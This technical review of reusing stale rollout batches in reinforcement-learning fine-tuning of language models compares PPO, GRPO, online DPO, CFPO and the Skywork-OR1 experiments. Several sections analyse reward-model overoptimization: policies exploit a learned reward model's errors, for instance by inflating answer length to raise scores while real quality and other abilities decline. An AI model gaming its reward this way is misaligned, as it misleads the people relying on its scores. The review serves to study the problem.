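| 16/16/1 and 64/16/1 | Differs | 256 in both | 4 in both |

The first comparison suits a developer who has a fixed batch and wants to know whether to split it, but it mixes all three effects. The last comparison isolates the effect of stale data. Both runs take four steps for every 64 problems and average over the same number of rollouts, but the first run generates new answers before each step. This comparison is slow to run because it requires generating many small batches.

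Comparisons between the two methods also depend on the chart's horizontal axis. After the same number of batches, both runs have generated equally many answers, but the one with reuse has taken more steps. After the same number of steps, the strict on-policy run has generated more answers. Comparing by batches is more useful to a developer who spends mostly on generation. Comparing by steps comes closer to showing whether the model learns as much from an old rollout as from a fresh one, provided the mini-batches are the same size.

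Lowering the learning rate only partly separates the effect of staleness from the effect of moving the weights further. Four passes over a batch at a quarter of the learning rate move the weights about as far as one step at the full rate. But the policy then changes so little between passes that the ratios stay close to 1, leaving hardly any staleness to measure.

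## Fine-tuning on human preferences: reuse under a learned reward model

In the original form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model trained on human preferences. Two studies from 2024 found that, in this setting, two updates per batch did almost no harm, but many more slowed learning. Repeated passes over the same answers can save samples, but they also move the policy further from the starting model. This drift matters more here than in mathematics, because a policy that moves far enough can learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

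### Why drift costs more under a reward model

A reward model is reliable only near its training data, whereas a checker works about equally well on any style of text. Away from that data, the reward model scores some answers too high, and training makes these overrated answers more likely along with the good ones. This can lead to overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers stalls or falls.

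The penalty on drift holds this back, but only partly. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course, derives the policy that maximizes the reward minus the penalty:

π*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where ρ is the starting model, β is the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Any error in the reward r goes into the exponent. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely under the starting model, but the reward model scores one of them a point higher by mistake. With β = 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used, the optimal policy prefers the overrated answer by a factor of exp(1/0.05), or about 485 million. Real training stops long before it gets there. How much a policy exploits such errors therefore depends on how far training takes it.

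A strict on-policy run can still exploit the reward model's errors. Fresh samples keep the gradient of the reward model's score accurate, but the errors in that score stay the same throughout the run. Reusing batches makes this exploitation worse only if it causes more drift for the same gain in quality, so the useful comparison is between runs at equal drift.

Lambert considers checkable rewards much less prone to overoptimization than learned ones, and says that many recipes for reasoning models have dropped the penalty on drift. Recent recipes for models that use tools are mostly designed to limit staleness instead.

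### Splitting batches when the goal is far away

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tested splitting and repeating separately. To test splitting, they kept the mini-batch at 64 answers and used batches of 64, 128, 192 and 256 answers, which gave one to four updates per batch. After the same number of steps, all the runs have sampled the same number of answers, so they differ only in how old the answers are, as 16/16/1 and 64/16/1 do.

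Most of their language model experiments used artificial preferences about length, because length is easy to measure exactly. A reward model learned the preference from pairs of answers, PPO trained the policy on the reward model's scores, and the researchers checked the actual lengths. They set up three tasks:

- **Min Length:** the shorter answer wins. The best answers are ones the starting model rarely writes.
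- **Mode Length:** the answer closer to the average length in the dataset wins, so the starting model is already near the goal.
- **Skew Length:** the shorter answer wins again, but 95% of the answers in the preference data are artificially shortened. The reward model therefore learns mostly from text unlike the starting model's own.

On Min Length, the runs with one or two updates per batch raised the reward model's score faster than those with three or four, and their fresher data also led to shorter answers. The advantage of fewer updates was larger on Skew Length. On Mode Length, the number of updates per batch made almost no difference. With other algorithms, the runs on fresher data were sometimes unstable.

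Old answers are a good substitute for new ones when the policy needs to change only slightly. If it has to reach answers that it rarely writes at first, new batches contain more of them as training goes on, while an old batch still reflects the earlier policy. Tajwar and colleagues expect real preference training to be closer to Min Length than to Mode Length, since human preference data tend to favour answers much longer than those the starting model writes.

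They checked this on the instruction-following tasks of *AlpacaFarm*, with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. In place of human judges, a "gold" reward model labelled the preference data and scored the trained policies, while a separate reward model was used to train them. Larger batches again led to lower gold reward, both for REINFORCE and for reward-weighted regression, which trains the model to imitate its own answers, with more weight on those that have high rewards.

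### Repeating passes on the length task

To test reuse, Tajwar and colleagues returned to Min Length and varied the number of passes over each batch. PPO did about as well with eight passes as with one. In best-of-N training, where the model samples several answers to each prompt and imitates the best, two passes worked better than one, but many passes did worse.

They attribute this to clipping, which limits PPO's updates but is absent from best-of-N. The best-of-N loss keeps pulling the policy towards answers from an older version of itself, which holds back exploration. Clipping may also explain why eight passes made so little difference to PPO in either direction. If it had removed most of the gradient by the later passes, those passes would have changed the policy very little.

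How well this result supports reuse depends on whether the runs are compared at equal gradient steps or equal numbers of samples. The chart plots answer length against gradient steps. If the runs took equal steps, the one with eight passes matched the strict on-policy run with only an eighth as many sampled answers. But the text compares the best-of-N runs at a fixed sampling budget. If the PPO runs were compared that way too, the run with eight passes did eight times as much gradient computation for the same result. In either case, the preferences were artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how eight passes would affect a policy trained on human judgements.

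### Win rate and drift on summaries

The most detailed test of staleness under a reward model comes from Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, as Stiennon and colleagues had. They replaced the human labels with those of a 6.7-billion-parameter gold reward model, trained a smaller reward model on the new labels, and trained the policy on the smaller model's scores. They then measured how often the gold model scored the policy's summary above one written by a person. Because the policy never trained on the gold model's scores, exploiting the smaller model's errors wouldn't improve this win rate.

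In the main experiment, the policy and the small reward model each had 410 million weights. Before reinforcement learning, the policy's win rate was 25%. Each run took 256 optimizer steps with 512 summaries per step, or about 131,000 summaries in total. The runs differed in N, the number of mini-batches that the policy generated before training on them. With N = 1, training was strictly on-policy and the policy generated 256 batches. With N = 64, it generated four batches of 32,768 summaries, and the last step on each batch used summaries that were 63 steps old. As in the length experiments, all runs had the same number of steps, mini-batch size and number of samples.

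With PPO, the win rate was highest at N = 1 and fell roughly with the logarithm of N. N = 1 and N = 2 gave very similar results, which agrees with the small difference between one and two updates per batch on Min Length.

Plotted against drift, however, win rate followed roughly the same curve for all values of N. A policy trained on stale data had about the same win rate as a strict on-policy policy that had drifted equally far. In this experiment, splitting slowed progress along the curve but didn't cause extra exploitation of the reward model. The stalest runs made little progress, though, so they may not show what happens at high drift.

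The measure of drift also does not capture how concentrated the policy's own distribution is, which affects KL. Noukhovitch and colleagues approximated KL by the starting model's perplexity on the policy's summaries, which measures only how unlikely they are under the starting model. A policy that always wrote the starting model's most likely summary would have a low perplexity but a substantial KL, because it would have lost all its variety. Two runs on the same curve could therefore differ in diversity.

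### Which losses tolerate old answers

Noukhovitch and colleagues compared PPO with three other methods. One was online DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), in which the policy writes two summaries of a post and the reward model picks the better one, y₊, over the worse one, y₋. Training then minimizes

−log σ( β log [ π(y₊ | x) / ρ(y₊ | x) ] − β log [ π(y₋ | x) / ρ(y₋ | x) ] ),

where ρ is again the starting model. The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the better summary relative to the worse one, compared with the starting model.

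PPO was the best method on fresh data, but both it and RLOO lost much of their performance as N grew. Online DPO degraded the least. At N = 4 it reached a higher win rate with lower drift than the others, and at N = 64 it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount.

Training on two summaries per post isn't enough to explain why online DPO does better on old data. The researchers tested this by having the model imitate the better of two summaries without pushing the worse one down, and this method also did badly on old data. They suggest that online DPO benefits from the contrast between the good and the bad summary. The form of the loss may also contribute. It contains no importance ratio, and the original version of DPO trains on a fixed set of preferences, so it never needed answers from the current policy. A preference between two summaries also stays valid when the policy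 changes, unlike an advantage, whose baseline goes out of date.

RLOO had to be modified to handle stale data. An earlier proposal replaced log π_θ in its loss with log (π_θ / π_old), where π_old is the behaviour policy. This doesn't correct for staleness, because log π_old is constant with respect to θ and so the gradient doesn't change. The performance of this version had fallen to zero by N = 16. Noukhovitch and colleagues used the ratio itself instead of its logarithm and added PPO's clipping, which kept RLOO learning at N = 16.

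Larger policies also tolerated stale data better. With online DPO, the researchers compared policies of 410 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion weights, all trained with the same small reward model. The smallest policy ended far from the best results at N = 16 and N = 32, while the largest stayed close to them even at N = 64. With a larger reward model, the policy reached the same win rate with less drift, because a better reward model is harder to exploit. But the policy didn't tolerate stale data any better, because improving the reward model doesn't make an old answer more informative about the current policy.

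Slightly stale data also did no visible harm to a larger chatbot. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's open model with eight billion weights, against a reward model trained on GPT-4o's preferences. In one version, the policy generated each batch while training on the previous one, so its data were always one step old. With online DPO, both this version and the strictly on-policy one beat human-written answers 57.2% of the time, according to GPT-4o. With PPO, the win rates were 52.6% for the stale version and 53.0% for the on-policy one.

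### More passes, more drift

Noukhovitch and colleagues also tested one to three updates on the same mini-batch, using online DPO on data that were already one step old. For the policies with 410 million and 1 billion weights, more updates gave a higher win rate for the same number of sampled summaries, which is useful when generation is the bottleneck. But at all three model sizes, the policy drifted further to reach a given win rate.

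Splitting left the relation between win rate and drift unchanged, whereas repeating made it worse. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first comes from PPO and the second from online DPO, but the difference is plausible. Repeated passes reinforce the accidental features of each answer and, with a learned reward model, any mistake that model made in scoring it. Much of the extra drift may therefore be toward details that the gold model doesn't reward.

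The policy also drifted further under another method of learning more from each step. The researchers had it write four summaries per post and trained it only on the best and the worst. The gap in reward between those two was about twice as large as with two summaries, and the policy reached the same win rate in half as many steps. A stronger training signal can evidently increase drift even without repeated passes.

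### Answer length and lost abilities in Llama 3

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, changed what happens to a token once its importance ratio has moved. Their method, CFPO, replaces clipping with a quadratic penalty and maximizes

w A − ( |A| / 2ε ) (w − 1)²,

where w is the ratio and A is the advantage. The slope of this expression with respect to w is A − ( |A| / ε )(w − 1). For A = 1 and ε = 0.2, it is 1 at w = 1, 0.5 at w = 1.1 and 0 at w = 1.2. At w = 1.3 it is −0.5, so the optimizer pulls the token back, whereas clipping would only remove its gradient.

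The CFPO paper tests its method with a learned reward model on Llama3-8B and compares it with RLOO using PPO's clipping. Both methods use a rollout batch of 512 and a training batch of 64, which makes 8 updates per pass over the rollout batch if the two sizes count the same unit. The penalty on drift is either 0.0001 or zero.

Under RLOO, the reward rose quickly and then levelled off, while answers became longer and clipping affected a growing share of tokens. Under CFPO, the reward rose steadily, answer length stayed stable, fewer ratios left the clipping range, and the KL between consecutive policies stayed under control. The table compares the final models. AlpacaEval gives the percentage of comparisons with a reference answer that a model wins, and its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.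 The last column averages six tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | IFEval | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.5 | 5.2 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| RLOO | 18.2 | 7.3 | 47.0 | 53.1 |
| RLOO, no drift penalty | 16.4 | 8.2 | 44.1 | 50.5 |
| CFPO | 17.1 | 11.3 | 55.6 | 57.7 |
| CFPO, no drift penalty | 16.1 | 11.6 | 54.2 | 57.2 |

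RLOO raised the raw win rate by almost 15 points but the length-corrected win rate by only 2. The policy had mainly learned to write longer answers, which score well. It also lost other abilities. Its accuracy on Winogrande, a test with two options per question, fell from 72% to 54%, barely better than guessing. CFPO reduced these losses and improved more after the length correction with the same reward model, though it still gained about 6 points from length.

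The experiment didn't include a strict on-policy run, but it offers indirect evidence about reuse. Both objectives have the same slope at w = 1, so CFPO and RLOO make the same first update on a batch if they start from the same policy. Systematic differences between them must therefore come from the later updates on each batch. This means that how a trainer handles those later updates affected how much the policy exploited the reward model.

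This doesn't mean that stale data caused the exploitation. CFPO also updates its policy more conservatively, because its slope shrinks as soon as a ratio starts to move in the favoured direction. Its policy may have kept more of its abilities only because it had changed less by the end. Comparing the two methods at equal drift from the starting model would help settle this, but for these runs Çağatan and colleagues plotted the KL between consecutive policies, which measures the size of updates rather than total drift.

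### Splitting against repeating, with a checker

The same paper directly compares splitting and repeating, but on mathematics. Çağatan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 competition problems and rewarded correct answers, so they used no reward model. They tested four values, up to 8, for both the number of passes and the batch ratio (batch size divided by mini-batch size). They ran every combination with each of two objectives, GRPO and CFPO, for a total of 32 runs.

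Splitting each batch into mini-batches didn't by itself cause GRPO to collapse, even at a batch ratio of 8, but making about 8 passes over the same batch made training unstable. Both settings take 8 steps per batch, so the number of updates per batch isn't enough to predict whether training stays stable. Noisy gradients don't explain the instability either, since the split runs used smaller mini-batches and were more stable.

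A likely reason is that the steps in a split batch use different answers, so their effects on any one answer partly cancel out. In repeated passes, every step pushes the same tokens in the same direction, and their ratios soon leave the clipping range. This fits the measurements, which show that the share of clipped tokens rose sharply before training became unstable.

The effects of extra passes and batch splitting also added up. GRPO was stable with 4 passes over an unsplit batch but could collapse with 4 passes if the batch was split. A developer who adds passes to a recipe that already splits its batches may therefore reach the limit well before 8 passes. The limit is also easy to misjudge from published settings because libraries differ. When the mini-batch is smaller than the batch, verl takes several optimizer steps, whereas TRL, in the version used here, supported reuse only through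 repeated passes.

The researchers used TRL to test repeated passes on three model sizes, again with a checker. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, by models without prior instruction training.

| Model and objective | 2 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes | 16 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 50.6 | 55.8 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, CFPO | 51.4 | 57.4 | 53.0 | 38.0 |
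| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 64.2 | 64.8 | 46.2 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, CFPO | 63.4 | 61.6 | 59.4 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 73.0 | 72.2 | 71.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CFPO | 70.4 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 20.6 |

Going from 2 to 4 passes did little harm. With GRPO, the two smaller models broke down at 8 passes and the largest at 16. Larger policies were also more robust in the summary experiments. CFPO delayed the breakdown, but it didn't beat GRPO by much at settings where both were stable.

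These limits may not carry over to preference training. Other recent work on stale data also concentrates on reasoning tasks. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, studied mathematics, reasoning and tool use, and *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) covers competition mathematics and code. On such tasks, the score falls when training collapses. Under a reward model, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse. In the summary experiments, two or three updates on the same data were enough to increase drift. A developer who waits for training to become unstable would notice that problem too late.

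## Skywork-OR1: one, two and four updates per batch on a 7B reasoning model

A policy can exploit a checker much less than it can a reward model, so test scores show the harm from reuse more directly. Jujie He and colleagues measured that harm in May 2025 while developing Skywork-OR1, a family of reasoning models from Skywork AI. They trained the same model with one, two and four updates per batch, producing the extra updates both by splitting the batch and by repeating it. All the runs with reuse lost entropy early and then no longer improved reliably. The strict on-policy run improved more slowly but reached a higher final test score.

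### The baseline

The experiments start from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of its much larger R1 model. The baseline run uses the 64/64/1 setting with 16 answers per problem. The objective has no entropy bonus and no penalty on drift, so only the policy gradient affects entropy.

The trainer also drops every problem whose 16 answers are all right or all wrong, since those answers have zero advantage. As a policy's answers become more alike, this filter probably removes more problems, and each update then averages over fewer answers.

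He and colleagues tested the model on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems. After 2,700 batches, the strictly on-policy baseline reached an avg@8 of 69.2% on AIME 2024 and 53.3% on AIME 2025, and it solved 50.5% of the LiveCodeBench problems with a single attempt. The starting model scores 55.5%, 39.2% and 37.6% on the same three tests. Strict on-policy training alone brought the model about level with the released Skywork-OR1-7B, which scores 70.2%, 54.6% and 47.6%.

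### Two and four updates per batch

The table lists the baseline and the runs that differ from it only in how they use a batch. Each setting again lists problems per batch, problems per update, and passes, in that order. The first five rows are the main experiment, and the last three are controls.

| Setting | Updates per batch | Answers per update | Entropy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64/64/1 (baseline) | 1 | 1,024 | Declines gradually |
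| 64/32/1 | 2 | 512 | Soon falls to a very low level |
| 64/64/2 | 2 | 1,024 | Soon falls to a very low level |
| 64/16/1 | 4 | 256 | Soon falls to a very low level |
| 64/64/4 | 4 | 1,024 | Soon falls to a very low level |
| 32/32/1 | 1 | 512 | No early collapse |
| 16/16/1 | 1 | 256 | No early collapse |
| 256/64/1 | 4 | 1,024 | Collapses early, possibly faster than 64/16/1 |

Once entropy was very low, the average score on the three tests no longer rose consistently. He and colleagues compare the runs after equal numbers of batches, which in the first five rows also means equal numbers of generated answers. At equal numbers of batches, the runs with reuse had taken two or four times as many optimizer steps as the baseline but still ended with lower scores.

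Each setting has only one run, and the scores are noisy. *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a standard error of 1.8 points for an AIME 2024 score with 16 answers per problem. With the 8 answers used here, it would be about 2.5 points, so a small gap between two settings is weak evidence of a real difference. The overall pattern is harder to attribute to chance, because all four runs with reuse lost their entropy early and none of the strict on-policy runs did.

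Chen and colleagues at NVIDIA independently saw the same collapse. They started from the same 7B model and its 14B counterpart, again without an entropy bonus or a drift penalty. In early experiments, entropy collapsed after about 100 steps with two or four updates per batch, whereas one update consistently prevented this. They used strict on-policy training from then on, and their finished 7B model scores 69.0% on AIME 2024 and 53.6% on AIME 2025, almost the same as the Skywork baseline.

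Two updates per batch did almost no harm in the summarization experiments by Noukhovitch and colleagues. But their main runs lasted 256 optimizer steps, about a tenth as long as the Skywork baseline. If strict on-policy training improves more slowly at first and performs better only later, a short run can end before the difference appears.

The Skywork results also seem to conflict with those of Çağatan and colleagues, who found that splitting a batch into eight parts did not make GRPO collapse. Part of the conflict comes from the word "collapse", which in their experiments meant a breakdown of training. The Skywork runs with batch reuse didn't break down, but their entropy fell and their scores stagnated, which is easy to miss without a strict on-policy run for comparison.

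### Stale data or noisy gradients

Noisier gradients could contribute to the lower scores of the runs that split a batch, because those runs use only 512 or 256 answers per update. Noisier gradients cannot explain the lower scores of the runs that repeat a batch.

To separate noise from staleness, He and colleagues trained strict on-policy runs with smaller batches. They paired 32/32/1 with 64/32/1, and 16/16/1 with 64/16/1, so that both runs in a pair had the same number of answers per update. Neither small-batch run lost its entropy early. Both improved steadily, and after enough batches each scored higher than its paired run with reuse. They therefore suspect that stale data is the main reason the runs with reuse scored lower.

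Noisier gradients do seem to have slowed learning, but without causing the loss of entropy. In another comparison, strict on-policy runs with 16, 32 and 64 problems per batch used 16, 32 and 64 GPUs respectively, so that they took similar amounts of time. Larger batches led to better test scores, although the entropy curves were almost the same. Runs with 4, 8 and 16 answers per problem showed the same pattern.

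The control doesn't equalize how far the weights move. After 500 batches, for example, 16/16/1 has taken 500 optimizer steps and 64/16/1 has taken 2,000. The second run may have lower entropy partly because it has gone further in training.

However, the number of steps alone probably does not explain the collapse. For Chen and colleagues, entropy collapsed after 100 batches with four updates each, or 400 steps. The Skywork baseline took 2,700 steps, and its entropy declined only gradually. But the same number of steps can move a policy different distances, because steps on different answers partly cancel out. A plot of drift from the starting model would show how much this matters, but the published curves for these runs cover only entropy and test scores.

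### A larger batch did not help

If the policy collapses because it overfits to a few answers, a more varied batch might prevent the collapse. He et al. tested this by raising the batch from 64 to 256 problems while keeping four updates per batch. Entropy still collapsed early, possibly faster than with 64 problems.

Like the baseline, the 256/64/1 run has 1,024 answers per update and uses each answer once, but three quarters of its answers are one to three updates old when it trains on them. This small delay accompanied a very different entropy curve, even though the gradients were no noisier. The two runs still differ in the number of updates per batch.

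### Fixed entropy bonuses

Reuse is sometimes hard to avoid, for instance in asynchronous systems. He and colleagues therefore looked for ways to keep entropy up despite stale data. The most direct is an entropy bonus, which adds

α × H

to the objective, where H is the policy's entropy and α sets the strength of the bonus.

In early runs, the bonus prevented collapse better with α = 0.005 than with α = 0.001, and test scores were higher. But none of the five values tried on a partly trained Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, with two updates per batch, worked. With α = 0.0001, entropy still fell towards zero. With 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, entropy eventually rose sharply and the model collapsed, sooner for larger values. A suitable value may exist between 0.0001 and 0.0005, but it would be hard to find in advance and might not suit other data. In two further runs with α = 0.001 and otherwise identical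 settings, entropy fell steadily on one set of mathematics problems and rose steadily on another.

Others have had similar trouble with fixed bonuses. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) describes a GRPO run in which entropy was stable at first but fluctuated wildly after step 200, while performance levelled off. According to the same paper, a constant α often works for robots and games, but a language model's entropy can change drastically in the middle of training. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that computing the bonus exactly takes a lot of memory when the vocabulary is large, because it requires the scores of all possible next tokens.

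### Adaptive entropy control

He and colleagues replaced the fixed bonus with one that reacts to the current entropy. They set a target of 0.2, which is about the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 95% and 5%. A coefficient c starts at zero and changes after every batch:

- If entropy is below 0.2, c rises by 0.005.
- If entropy is above 0.2, c falls by 0.005.

The bonus uses α = c while entropy is at or below the target and α = 0 otherwise. After ten batches below the target, starting from c = 0, the coefficient would be 0.05, five times the largest fixed value that made entropy shoot up. The rule can use values this large because it switches the bonus off as soon as entropy rises above the target. For the same reason, the bonus acts only as a floor and doesn't stop entropy from falling to 0.2.

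To test the method with reused batches, the researchers added it to the 64/16/1 run. It prevented the collapse and raised the test score, but entropy remained unstable. They suspect that the bonus, which is computed over the whole vocabulary, also raises the probability of many tokens that make no sense in context. They found entropy acceptably stable with one or two updates per batch, but advise against the method when the number of updates is large.

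*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports that adaptive entropy regularization alleviates entropy collapse. Later variants differ mainly in how they adjust the regularization coefficient. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* sets lower and upper limits for entropy and changes the coefficient in proportion to how far entropy lies outside them, whereas the Skywork rule always changes it by the same amount.

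*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) does without a bonus and reweights the tokens of each batch. It estimates how much each token's update raises or lowers entropy, multiplies the raising updates by 1 + λ and the lowering ones by 1 − λ, and chooses λ so that the two sides balance:

λ = (D − U) / (D + U),

where U is the total rise and D is the total fall. If the updates in a batch would raise entropy by 2 units and lower it by 6, λ is 4/8 = 0.5. The weighted rise is then 1.5 × 2 = 3 and the weighted fall is 0.5 × 6 = 3. No one has to choose a coefficient in advance, because λ comes from the batch itself. The paper presents the value as a way to stabilize entropy and doesn't claim that it is the best one for every task or stage of training.

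### Looser upper clipping limits

The other remedy was clip-higher. He and colleagues again used the 64/16/1 run, kept the lower limit at 0.8 and raised the upper one:

| Upper limit | Entropy | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Collapses early | Poor |
| 1.25 | Falls more slowly | Better |
| 1.265 | Falls more slowly | Better |
| 1.28 | Rises sharply | No improvement |

The value that failed, 1.28, is the one DAPO uses, and it is only slightly higher than 1.265. Each value was tested in only one run, so the exact boundary between success and failure is uncertain, but a developer can't assume that a published limit will work for another model or dataset.

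This experiment also helps explain why reuse lowers entropy. All four runs split the batch in the same way, but entropy collapsed, declined slowly or rose sharply depending only on the upper clipping limit. Stale answers therefore don't lower entropy by a fixed amount. Much of the drop in the original run must have come from clipping at 1.2, which limits how much the probability of rare tokens can rise from the second update on.

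Clip-higher may not be enough in other cases. Chen and colleagues plot a run with reused batches as an example of entropy collapse, and that run already used clip-higher. In the Skywork experiments, entropy fell faster with either remedy than under strict on-policy training, even where the remedy raised the test score.

### What the extra updates cost

He and colleagues also timed three of the runs, all on 32 GPUs. The table gives the hours for 1,000 batches. "Other" includes computing the rewards.

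| Setting | Generation | Updates | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64/64/1 | 90 | 8 | 18 | 116 |
| 64/32/1 | 87 | 10 | 17 | 114 |
| 64/16/1 | 90 | 12 | 16 | 118 |

Four updates per batch took 2 hours longer than one, because generation took most of the time. An optimizer step took 7 minutes with strict on-policy training and 1.8 minutes with four updates per batch. At these rates, 4,000 updates would take about 464 hours with strict on-policy training and 118 hours with four updates per batch. Making four full passes over each batch would take longer than splitting it into four parts, with about 32 hours of updates and a total of roughly 140 hours.

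Generation takes most of the training time in larger models too. For Skywork-OR1-32B, 1,000 batches took 309 hours, of which 223 went to generation and 27 to updates. Chen and colleagues likewise report that generation took about 80% of their training time.

Each doubling of the number of GPUs saves less generation time than the last. Generating 1,024 answers took 375 seconds with 32 GPUs, 270 with 64, 225 with 128 and 205 with 256, so eight times the hardware cut the time by less than half. With enough GPUs, the time depends mainly on the longest answer. Adding GPUs alone therefore can't make strict on-policy updates as fast as reused-batch updates.

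He and colleagues still advise against extra updates solely for speed. A batch takes about the same time in all three timed runs, so comparing them after equal numbers of batches is nearly the same as comparing them after equal hours. In a long enough run, strict on-policy training gave the better model for the same time on the same hardware. The 4,000 updates with reuse take little extra time, but the last ones barely help if entropy has already collapsed. He and colleagues make an exception for training with an effective remedy for entropy collapse. Reuse might also be better for a short run, because strict on-policy training improves the model more slowly at first.

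For developers with GPUs to spare, the Skywork-OR1 paper recommends generating more answers per batch instead. Generation time then rises only slightly, and the update has a more accurate gradient. In the paper's comparisons of batch sizes and group sizes, more GPUs and more answers gave better scores in similar time, which supports this recommendation.

### Where the Skywork team itself used two updates

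Two updates per batch can work well with adaptive entropy control. He et al. used this combination to train Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, one of their released models. Its entropy generally stayed above the target of 0.2, and its AIME 2024 score kept rising. It ended at 69.8% on AIME 2024 and 52.3% on AIME 2025, which is 0.4 and 2.3 points below Skywork-OR1-7B, which they trained with one update per batch.

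The Math model needed more training to reach that result. Based on the published schedules, its trainer generated about 9.2 million answers and took 4,320 optimizer steps, compared with 6.1 million answers and 1,320 steps for Skywork-OR1-7B. The recipes also differ in other ways, such as the starting context length, which was 8,000 tokens for the Math model and 16,000 for Skywork-OR1-7B, so reuse may not have caused the difference.

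The team's experiments on gradual context lengthening, truncated answers, sampling temperature and the drift penalty also used two updates per batch, with adaptive entropy control and a target entropy of 0.2. The team favored a high sampling temperature partly because, at a temperature of 0.6, entropy began very low or collapsed within about 100 steps. Since reuse speeds up that collapse, a low temperature might do less harm under strict on-policy training. The finding that a drift penalty holds back later progress also comes from runs with reuse, and He and colleagues applied it to their strict on-policy models.

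## Microsoft's comparison of drift and output diversity

In *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research ran a comparison similar to Skywork's and measured how far each run drifted from the starting model, which Skywork's published curves don't show. The run with one update per batch drifted less than the run with two, kept more entropy and produced more varied answers. It also scored about two points higher on AIME with one attempt per problem, but with 16 attempts the advantage disappeared on one of the two AIME tests. It's unclear how much of the lower drift comes from fresh data, because the strict on-policy run may have taken only half as many optimizer steps.

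### The two runs

Both runs trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model used for the Skywork baseline, on mathematics problems from Skywork's training set. Each batch had 256 problems with 16 answers each, or 4,096 rollouts. In the notation of the Skywork experiments, the settings were 256/256/1 and 256/128/1. Both runs lasted 500 steps and used GRPO with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer and no drift penalty.

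The run with two updates also used clipping at 0.8 and 1.2 and an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.001. Clipping would have had no effect on the strict on-policy run, so of the two, only the bonus is a further difference between the runs. The reuse was about as mild as possible, because half of the rollouts were fresh and the other half were one optimizer step old.

The table gives average scores over five checkpoints from steps 420 to 500.

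| Test | Updates per batch | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1 | 93.90 | 96.21 | 97.43 | 98.16 | – |
| MATH-500 | 2 | 92.97 | 95.60 | 97.14 | 98.20 | – |
| AIME 2024 | 1 | 55.42 | 66.60 | 74.37 | 78.81 | 81.33 |
| AIME 2024 | 2 | 53.50 | 65.62 | 73.92 | 78.07 | 80.00 |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 38.37 | 46.58 | 53.65 | 58.54 | 62.66 |
| AIME 2025 | 2 | 36.21 | 44.05 | 51.60 | 59.02 | 66.67 |

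On pass@1, the strict on-policy run leads by 1.9 points on AIME 2024 and 2.2 points on AIME 2025. Averaging over five checkpoints would reduce the NVIDIA team's standard error of 1.8 points for 16 answers per problem to about 0.8. The difference between two runs would then have a standard error of about 1.1, so each lead is a little under two standard errors. The strict on-policy run also leads on the third test, but the paper reports no repeats with other random seeds.

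Neither run seems to have improved AIME scores. The starting model scored 55.5% on AIME 2024 and 39.2% on AIME 2025 in tests by He and colleagues, so the strict on-policy run ended about where it began and the other run slightly lower. This comparison is rough because the two teams' test settings may differ. The token limit is a likely cause of the lack of improvement, since training cut answers off well below the starting model's average length on AIME 2024. If training under that limit lowered AIME scores, the strict on-policy run could have scored higher than the other partly because it had changed less from the starting model.

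### Lower drift or fewer steps

KL from the starting model was lower throughout training with one update per batch than with two, and entropy was higher. The entropy result is more convincing because the run with two updates had an entropy bonus and still ended up with lower entropy. However, the bonus was a weak safeguard, since the same coefficient of 0.001 didn't reliably keep entropy up in the Skywork experiments. The bonus also complicates the KL result because it changes the policy for reasons unrelated to reward.

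Hao and colleagues say they compare the runs after the same number of optimization steps. That can mean two things:

- **A step is one batch.** Both runs then generated about 2 million answers, but the run with two updates took 1,000 optimizer steps and the other took 500.
- **A step is one optimizer step.** Both runs then took 500, but the strict on-policy run generated 2 million answers and the other only 1 million.

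The first reading is more likely, because verl, the library Microsoft used, normally counts one step per rollout batch. Under that reading, the test scores favour strict on-policy training more, since it would have done better with the same answers and half the updates. But the drift result becomes much weaker, because KL close to the starting model grows roughly with the square of the distance the weights have moved. If twice as many steps move the weights twice as far in the same direction, KL is about four times as high even when every answer is fresh.

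The training rewards fit this reading too. Early on, the run with two updates had similar or slightly higher rewards, as expected of a run that is further along. Hao and colleagues suspect that this run overfitted, because its test scores ended up lower. A plot of test scores against KL would show whether it drifted further for the same score, but the paper includes such a plot only for its comparison of reward baselines.

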